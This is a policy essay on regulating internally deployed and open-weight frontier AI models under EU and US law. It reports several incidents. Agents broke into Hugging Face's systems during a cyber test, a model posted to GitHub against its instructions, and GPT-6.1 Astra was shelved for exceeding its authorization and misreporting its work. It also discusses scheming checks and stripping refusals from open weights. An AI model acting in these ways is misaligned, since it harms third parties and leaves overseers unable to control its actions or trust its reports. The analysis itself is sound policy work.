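In internal deployment, a developer trains a model, gives its own staff access, and releases the model months later or never. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predict in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the world's most advanced systems will first be used this way, and that companies will keep a growing number of them in-house, possibly for their entire service life. Companies have a commercial incentive to do this. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, and a model that does some of their work helps the company build its next model sooner. Selling access to that model would give competitors the same help.

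### The gap between internal use and release

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects newer examples from developers' own documents. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and more of them used the model over time. The company also used Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before release, and OpenAI staff appear to have used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5.

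According to Pistillo, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. The six months for GPT-4 are the time that one model waited for release, which is a different measure, so the lower figure does not mean that the gap has shrunk since then.

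In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a two-month lead would let the internal model handle tasks roughly a third longer than the public one can (2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34). A six-month lead would make them about 2.4 times as long.

The gap may be larger at some companies. According to an Axios report relayed in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. Insiders' impressions are weaker evidence than METR's estimate, but more recent.

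### How internal versions differ

Staff often work with a model that has fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, as Kwon and Casper (2026) describe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Researchers use helpful-only versions, and the company may let a model read its private code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite the system prompt or connect new tools, so they could cause harm with the model, either deliberately or through carelessness.

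The company knows who is using the model internally, and they are far fewer than the public, which lowers the risk. But each of them can do more with the model than a customer could.

Internal use of a model can also affect people outside the company who never operate it. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk as saying that his company's model Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content.

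Internal versions also change more often. Customers build products on a model and want it to keep behaving the same way, so developers sell distinct versions. Inside the company, engineers can fine-tune a model on the company's code one week, give it a new tool the next, and then split it into variants for different teams. An assessor who tested the model in January may find no single model in March that matches the test results.

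Using internal models for AI research influences every later model. OpenAI had aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. Kwon and Casper argue that the public should care about internal systems even if every released model is safe, because companies use the internal ones to decide what they can release next, and how soon.

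### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. METR later investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's technical report concluded that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). No customer had access to that model, so a rule that applied only at release would not yet have covered it. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test.

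That same month, OpenAI described a model for long-running tasks that had posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against its instructions. This was less serious than a break-in, but it also had effects outside the company.

The third case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to the model OpenAI had designated Critical in cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held the successor back in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. In November it instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as its new frontier model for the hardest projects.

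GPT-6.1 Astra's developer noticed in time that the model was dangerous because of its propensities rather than its capabilities. Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but it does not delete the weights or stop employees from using them. Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, Business Today reports.

### Theft of the weights

A thief can steal a model's weights even if the developer never decides to release the model. Internal models are especially attractive targets because they may be more capable than anything on sale. If the thief copies a helpful-only version, it has no trained refusals to remove.

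A model's weights can be copied quickly. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry out of a data centre in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than nine days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

Foreign governments may treat these models as intelligence targets. Kwon and Casper list stronger protections, such as development networks with no internet connection, hardware that prevents anyone from extracting the weights, and monitoring for disloyal employees. These cost money and slow researchers down, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to put them off. But companies do sometimes accept the delay. Business Today reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen its security.

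If the EU AI Act does not cover models used only inside the developer, its duty to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattack does not apply to them either.

### EU law: the argument for coverage

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo treats whether the Act covers it as an open question, though he thinks most internal use at the leading companies would be covered. His most persuasive argument combines an article of the Act with a passage from its preamble.

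1. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the Union. A developer that gives staff in its Paris office an internal coding agent arguably does this.
2. A general-purpose model needs tools, data and permissions to do useful work. Adding them makes the model part of a system.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
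4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply once staff start using the system, even if no customer ever does.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that using a model in the provider's own business already counts as placing it on the market. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity broadly enough to include a trader's use of goods in its own business, and the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of market placement. But he doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

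His third argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, an internal tool with a narrow model could face more regulation than one with a far more capable general model. Legislators probably didn't want that result, although the Act generally imposes lighter duties on models than on systems.

### EU law: the argument against coverage

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that a model in its research department is still at this stage, however much work the model does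 there.

Recital 97 limits the argument for coverage. Under it, duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The rule that treats an integrated model as placed on the market comes from the same recital, so a regulator cannot rely on that rule and dismiss the limit because it appears only in the preamble.

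Much then depends on how "essential" is interpreted. A model that sorts a company's old invoices probably falls within the limit, but one that ranks posts for millions of users does not, because the ranking is part of the service and may affect the users' rights. A model that helps to design the next commercial model is harder to classify. The developer could claim that its engineers would have managed without it, while a regulator could reply that they now depend on it to build the developer's product.

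Article 2(6) expressly excludes both systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific ...". Like the military exemption in Article 2(3), this one is based on purpose. Pistillo reads it narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole", and because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish the two kinds of research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research may extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production.

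By analogy, scientific AI research would be small, controlled and unrelated to products. Pistillo's examples are models that researchers train to have a certain flaw so they can study it, and models built to show how a neural network computes its answers. Work that makes chips run more efficiently or improves the training of future products would still fall under the Act.

He sees problems with both parts of the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is clearly scientific and also enormous, so scale may be an unreliable test. Purpose may be unreliable too, because a model in a purely scientific project might discover a new way of learning that the company then uses in its next product. The exclusion also has the weakness of any purpose-based exemption, since a model built to study dangerous behaviour may be dangerous itself.

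Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a system or model enters the market or service. Pistillo sees no conflict with the argument for coverage, because the exclusion concerns work on a model, not the work a model does once staff use it. But it is unclear how much of training the exclusion covers. It does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not intended to test its agents on Hugging Face's real systems, so lawyers could disagree about whether such an accident counts as real-world testing.

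The Commission expects a developer that plans to sell a model to assess its risks from the start of pretraining, but a developer that plans to keep its model in-house may have no such duty until staff start using it, or at all. Two developers could therefore have different legal duties while training identical models, because their plans for the models differ.

Geography also limits the Act's coverage. A US company whose American staff use a model in California does not obviously put anything into service in the EU. Pistillo notes that the Act also applies to foreign providers when a system's output is used in the EU, for instance when a company shares research from an internal system with its European staff. But that rule covers systems rather than models, and a company could avoid it by keeping the output out of the EU.

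### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, address internal use directly. Kwon and Casper compare them with the EU rules and with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their comparison dates from January 2026, before New York finalised the RAISE Act, so the act's final details may differ from those in the table. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

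| Law | Main trigger | Duties on internal use | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing on the market; for systems, also putting into service | Disputed for general-purpose models | A general description of safety processes, and incident reports; a detailed Model Report only when a model is placed on the market |
| SB 53 | Making a model available to a third party | Assess catastrophic risk from internal use; review the assessment before using a model "extensively" | Confidential quarterly summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
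| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | The same, plus registration of large developers | Confidential quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Federal bill | Release outside the developer's custody | Hand over materials on request | Code, training data and weights, if it asks for them |

In 2025, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release. The three American texts in the table define the word too narrowly for that reading, so they need separate provisions to cover internal use. The two state laws have such provisions.

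Neither state law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how much the company relies on the results. A developer with 20 engineers running a model day and night could claim that its use is not extensive because few people are involved, and a developer with 2,000 occasional users could claim the same because each person uses it little.

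Both laws require a developer's published safety framework to cover the risk that an internally used model circumvents oversight. The regulator receives only summaries of the risk assessments, without the test data or a description of the methods, and neither law provides for independent checks of the assessments. A developer that tested badly could therefore submit much the same summary as one that tested well.

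Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the two-month lead that METR estimated. If a company starts using a model internally at a random point in the quarter and releases it two months later, the release has a one-in-three chance of coming before the next summary is due. The regulator would then read about the risks of internal use after the public had the model.

The federal bill has a different weakness. It requires anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce to hand over materials, a requirement that arguably covers a company that uses its model only for its own research. But the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company that never releases its model could withhold the materials for years without triggering the ban.

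### Three gaps and a circular problem

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps across these frameworks: unclear scope, assessment at fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information. The disputes over Recital 97 and the word "extensively" are examples of unclear scope.

Assessing a model at fixed moments suits a product released in distinct versions. An internal system may never have a release date, because staff can begin with a few experiments and gradually come to depend on it. The EU's code of practice tries to address this by requiring a new assessment when something important changes, such as the tools a model can use. The two state laws similarly make developers specify which modifications require new disclosures. In each case, the developer decides what counts as important. Suppose engineers improve a model's success rate by 2 per cent every week, and the company treats any single improvement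 below 10 per cent as minor. After 13 weeks the rate is 29 per cent higher (1.02^13 ≈ 1.29), but none of the changes has required a new assessment.

A regulator normally has to establish that a law covers an activity before it can demand information about it. Whether the law covers an internal model depends on facts such as its training compute, capabilities and use, which only the company knows. The regulator needs these facts but cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies. If the model were public, reports from users, researchers and journalists might alert the regulator without the company's help.

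This problem is less severe for the best-known developers. Any regulator knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train advanced models, and could ask each company for a list of the models its staff use, if the law allowed such a general request. But the regulator could not easily check that the list was complete or find developers it didn't know about. Requiring companies to register, as the RAISE Act does, helps regulators find unknown developers, but it identifies the companies and not their models. The AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold. This would identify internal models too, but only if the Act covers them.

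Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and requires companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act had no equivalent, according to Kwon and Casper. Whistleblowers are more useful for exposing violations than for showing a regulator how a company ordinarily uses its models internally.

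Other industries give their regulators more access and information. Kwon and Casper mention nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must submit trial plans before testing begins. Some campaigners want AI regulation to move in this direction. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

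Kwon and Casper also suggest replacing the trigger. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work, or once the model has access to sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would follow the risk closely, but a regulator would struggle to verify either condition. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model before assessment would be easier to check, but it could require assessment of a harmless model that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

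### Why developers need room to test

Nobody can fully assess a finished model without running it, so some internal use has to come first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability assessments as procedures for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase the risk of severe harm. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that testing during development lets a company correct weaknesses before release. OpenAI's tests revealed Astra's cyber capabilities before the public had the model, and the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it had found itself. A law that required permission for every experiment could delay such discoveries.

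Kwon and Casper accept that a narrow research exemption would burden legitimate experiments, but a broad one would let companies call almost anything research. They also recognise that developers have real trade secrets, and that a regulator holding test results and weights could leak them or lose them to hackers. Banks and drug companies already give their regulators confidential information, but a government would need secure facilities and expert staff to handle AI developers' test results and weights.

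These arguments justify freedom to test a model, but they are much weaker grounds for using it across the company before the tests are finished. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies check models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, before using them internally. They also recommend that companies limit which employees may use the models and for what.

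annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would turn the same distinction into a rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Developers could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime, because a ban on further training would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, and an absolute floor on capability would spare ordinary models.

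The hash would also reduce the circular problem, because the auditor would know about a model before staff used it. It would not help if a developer hid a checkpoint or wrongly claimed that one was too weak to count, although the proposal would penalize wrong claims.

A waiting period would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face either, because OpenAI was testing the agents when they broke in. Restrictions on the test itself matter more for that danger. One example is cutting off the model's internet access, as OpenAI later did for training.

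## Models whose weights are published

A developer that keeps a model in-house can still restrict, retrain or delete it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it controls only its own copy. Nobody can reverse this step, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A hosting site can take the file down, which stops new downloads from that site, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. In February 2023, Meta tried to limit its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, people outside that group were sharing the weights over a peer-to-peer network.

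Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two leading open-weight models from 2026, in which safeguards barely interfered. One model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests.

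The publisher also can no longer see what people use the model for. A company that hosts open models knows which ones its customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that it could help the developer monitor use. But a user who wants privacy can run the model on their own hardware. A law that depends on purpose is therefore hard to apply at the moment of publication, because the publisher supplies the same file to everyone, for every use.

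### The last chance to assess

A test can affect who gets an open-weight model only if it happens before the weights are published, though later tests can still give defenders warning. The timing of tests differed widely across three Chinese models from summer 2026.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so anyone could download the model from that day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, finished assessing the model 22 days later, on 8 July. CAISI (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

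Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to hold back the weights for up to 11 days. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest closed models with strong cyber skills.

In August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of testing and safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model before Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which allows any use, military or civilian.

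A two-week delay is shorter than the time CAISI needed to evaluate GLM-5.2, if CAISI began on the day of release. Testers can find a serious problem during a short delay, but they have little time to try what a determined user could do by fine-tuning the model over several months.

### A licence that barred military use

Some developers publish weights but forbid certain uses in the licence. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence that they had built on Meta's Llama. That November, the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army.

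Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". A Meta director told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But the company had few ways to enforce its terms, because the researchers did not depend on it for anything after the download. (Reuters names the model as Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama, which had a different licence.)

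ChatBIT may not have been very capable. The researchers claimed that it beat some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not say how they measured performance or whether the tool was in service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most models' training data.

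Any fine-tuning data would be small compared with that. But if Pineau is right that the records added little, most of ChatBIT's capabilities came from Llama, which Meta had trained with no military purpose.

Pomfret and Pang also found that two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States considers linked to the PLA, had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing". These uses are known because the researchers wrote about them, and a military unit that published nothing could have done the same work without Meta finding out. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed to the same difficulty with Llama 3, whose terms also prohibited military applications.

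In November 2024, days after the Reuters report, Meta relaxed the prohibition to let US government agencies working on defence and national security, and their contractors, use Llama. The change, which Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* also mentions, required no retraining. American contractors were now allowed to do what the Chinese researchers had done without permission, so permission for military use depended on whose military it was for.

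### Why the Pentagon wants open models

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Oracle joined hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*).

Two of the companies, Nvidia and Reflection AI, were included largely for their work on open models. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which can run agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was developing open models but had not yet released one. Open models appeal to the Pentagon because it can inspect them and modify them for particular defence uses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that "safety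 and security is frankly enhanced with open-source".

Open weights would also settle much of what the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over. A ministry that has the weights and permission to change them can test for unwanted refusals for as long as it likes, then train them away, without negotiating with the developer or explaining what the model is for. It can also remove refusals that protect against misuse.

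Several companies in the agreements have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The developer of an open model running on a closed network could not check this, and the public would have to rely on the Pentagon's own rules.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It could not know who would download them, so before release it tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company assumed an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

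They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
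| Cybersecurity | Worse, or no better | Not compared |

OpenAI's internal threshold for serious concern is "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this threshold in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the test and concluded that the specially trained versions of gpt-oss-120b did not reach the threshold either.

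The extra training made much more difference in biology than in cybersecurity. Part of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, whereas the original model never refused the cyber tests. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, rather than to a lack of security knowledge. A model with stronger general abilities could therefore do much better on the same tests.

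OpenAI carried out this assessment without knowing what any user would do with the model. Two months later, EdgeRunner AI presented a military model built on gpt-oss-20b. Knowing about EdgeRunner beforehand would not have made OpenAI's test more informative about biology or cybersecurity. The test did not measure skill in artillery tactics or other military subjects, because those were not on OpenAI's list of dangerous capabilities.

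The test may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools. They add that further pretraining might give the model knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data.

### How long frontier skills stay closed

The developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, but open-weight models reach similar benchmark scores some months later. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists earlier and later estimates.

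AISI compared open and closed models only on cyber tasks. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well on individual skills as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tests of individual skills.

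| Estimate | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's general capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber skills of models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
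| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so they do not form a single trend. AISI warns against inferring the lag in other capabilities from its results, which cover only cyber skills. It also says the results do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

That second warning matters because capabilities can increase sharply in a few months. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, came only two months after Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, so at least for those skills, The Next Web goes too far in its headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

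The lag gives defenders time to prepare. A company with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in its software before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. The attackers' model may also be cheaper to run. AISI puts the cost of a long attempt to attack a simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

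### The open-source exceptions in the AI Act

Offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, even if the download is free. But the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties. Under Article 53, they do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. Under Article 54, those outside the EU do not need a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

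A model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its provider publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or restrict services above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama terms require services with more than 700 million users to obtain a separate licence, so the guidelines appear to exclude them.

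A separate exception covers open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules.

The EU AI Act's exceptions for open-source models don't apply to models that carry systemic risk, whose providers have all the duties of Article 55 whatever the licence. Some of these duties make little sense after the weights are published. Protecting weights against theft is pointless when anyone can download them, and the provider cannot withdraw the model after a serious incident.

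Many leading open models may never reach that class. Epoch AI estimates that several well-known ones used less compute than the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Score on Epoch AI's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (closed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 (open) | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 (open) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
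| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (open) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores far higher than GPT-4, but its developer used little more than a quarter as much compute, so it falls below the compute threshold that GPT-4 exceeds. The Commission could designate such a model anyway, but the designation could affect who gets the weights only if it came before publication.

The Act would not have required OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b unless the Commission had designated the model. The Act does not require providers of ordinary closed models to test for dangerous capabilities either, so the open-source exceptions are not the reason. The military exclusion is also irrelevant.

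### The marginal-risk objection

Kapoor and colleagues argue that we should measure an open model's danger by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. A model's explanation of a pathogen may sound alarming, but it doesn't make an attack any easier if the same information is already on Wikipedia.

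They propose that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should:

1. identify the threat and the likely attackers;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the additional risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against it;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They found six of seven earlier studies on misuse incomplete by this standard. They stress that the six studies may still be correct, but are not enough to show that open models add risk.

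The method can also produce evidence against openness. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt image models to a particular person and easily get round any safeguards. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools and defenders, who have better access to their own systems, could use the same models.

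The evidence on software flaws has since changed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Closed models might do the same, so this does not prove that open models have increased attacks. But a 2024 judgement that the marginal risk was low is not enough to decide whether a developer should publish a model in 2026.

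OpenAI's test of gpt-oss partly supports the objection. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the special training. OpenAI reasonably concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could obtain, which contributed to its decision to release the model.

However, the test covered a limited set of tasks, and the size of the difference in scores depended on how OpenAI set up each comparison. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same special training, so the test understates what attackers could already get from them and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. In biology, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent attackers who bypass o3's safeguards. Real attackers would probably get less out of o3, so that comparison makes gpt-oss look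 less dangerous.

Small additions can also add up. If Rₙ is the total risk after the nth release, the marginal risk of that release is

Mₙ = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁

and the marginal risks of N releases add up to R_N − R₀. Suppose the yearly chance of serious harm starts at 1 per cent, and a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. After 20 such releases, the chance could be 3 per cent, although every model passed. Better defences might lower the total in the meantime, but the rule does not guarantee this. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning, and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

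A comparison made on the day of release can also become outdated. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections, and calls for defined triggers for a new evaluation. The developer cannot recall the model at that point, but the results can inform defenders and the decision on the next release.

The marginal-risk objection does not count against testing before publication, because nobody can say how much a model adds to existing tools without measuring what it can do. It is a stronger objection to rules that would restrict a model because of its capabilities alone, since a capability that everyone already has may add no danger. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not cover unknown risks, so it cannot show that a model is free of dangerous abilities nobody thought to look for.

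### The benefits of openness

The decision to publish a model's weights also depends on the benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues note that their method does not weigh these against marginal risk. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to a developer. A company can adapt the model to a language or task that the developer neglected, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the company's copy. EdgeRunner AI's plan to give soldiers a model that works without a network connection also depends on being able to run the model locally.

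Publishing a model's weights also lets users decide which requests it should accept, a decision that the developer of a closed model makes alone. If many products depend on one closed model, they may all fail in the same way. Using a variety of adapted open models reduces this risk.

Publishing a model's weights helps assessors because anyone with enough computing power can examine the model without asking the developer or a ministry for access. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. Outside researchers may find a dangerous capability that the developer missed, but they need the training data to understand where it came from, and developers often keep that data private. Researchers can also repeat a test years later on the same weights, which is impossible with a closed model that its developer has retired.

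## Objections: whether danger lies in the model or in its use

Anyone who tests a model, whether or not its weights are public, assumes that the results help show how dangerous it is. Some critics reply that the danger depends on how people use the model. Others doubt that anyone can measure a capability without first choosing a use. Critics of military AI object that assessors are looking for the wrong dangers.

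### Context that a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying the context in which people use the model. Their first example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, as ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

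Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary bioengineering, so a model would have to refuse the whole field to be certain of never helping. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context separately. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did.

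In each case, the attacker gives the model only the harmless parts of a harmful project. Nobody has to trick the model into breaking its rules, so training the model to refuse more reliably would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, to operate where attackers use a model's output. They also think a company hosting a model can judge an account from hundreds of past requests more easily than a model can judge a single request.

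They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but removed that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented.

If context decides whether an output does harm, it seems natural to regulate how models are used. Fraud is already illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses. Medical and transport regulators know which errors in their fields injure patients or cause crashes. Under rules on uses, a company that uses a model only to sort invoices also wouldn't have to take precautions meant for weapons research.

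### Newsom's veto and the law he signed a year later

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to choose between these approaches when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models, and companies that supply the computing power to train them, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

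One reason he gave was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. This is an objection to using compute as a proxy for capability, and a law that also required tests of small models would address it.

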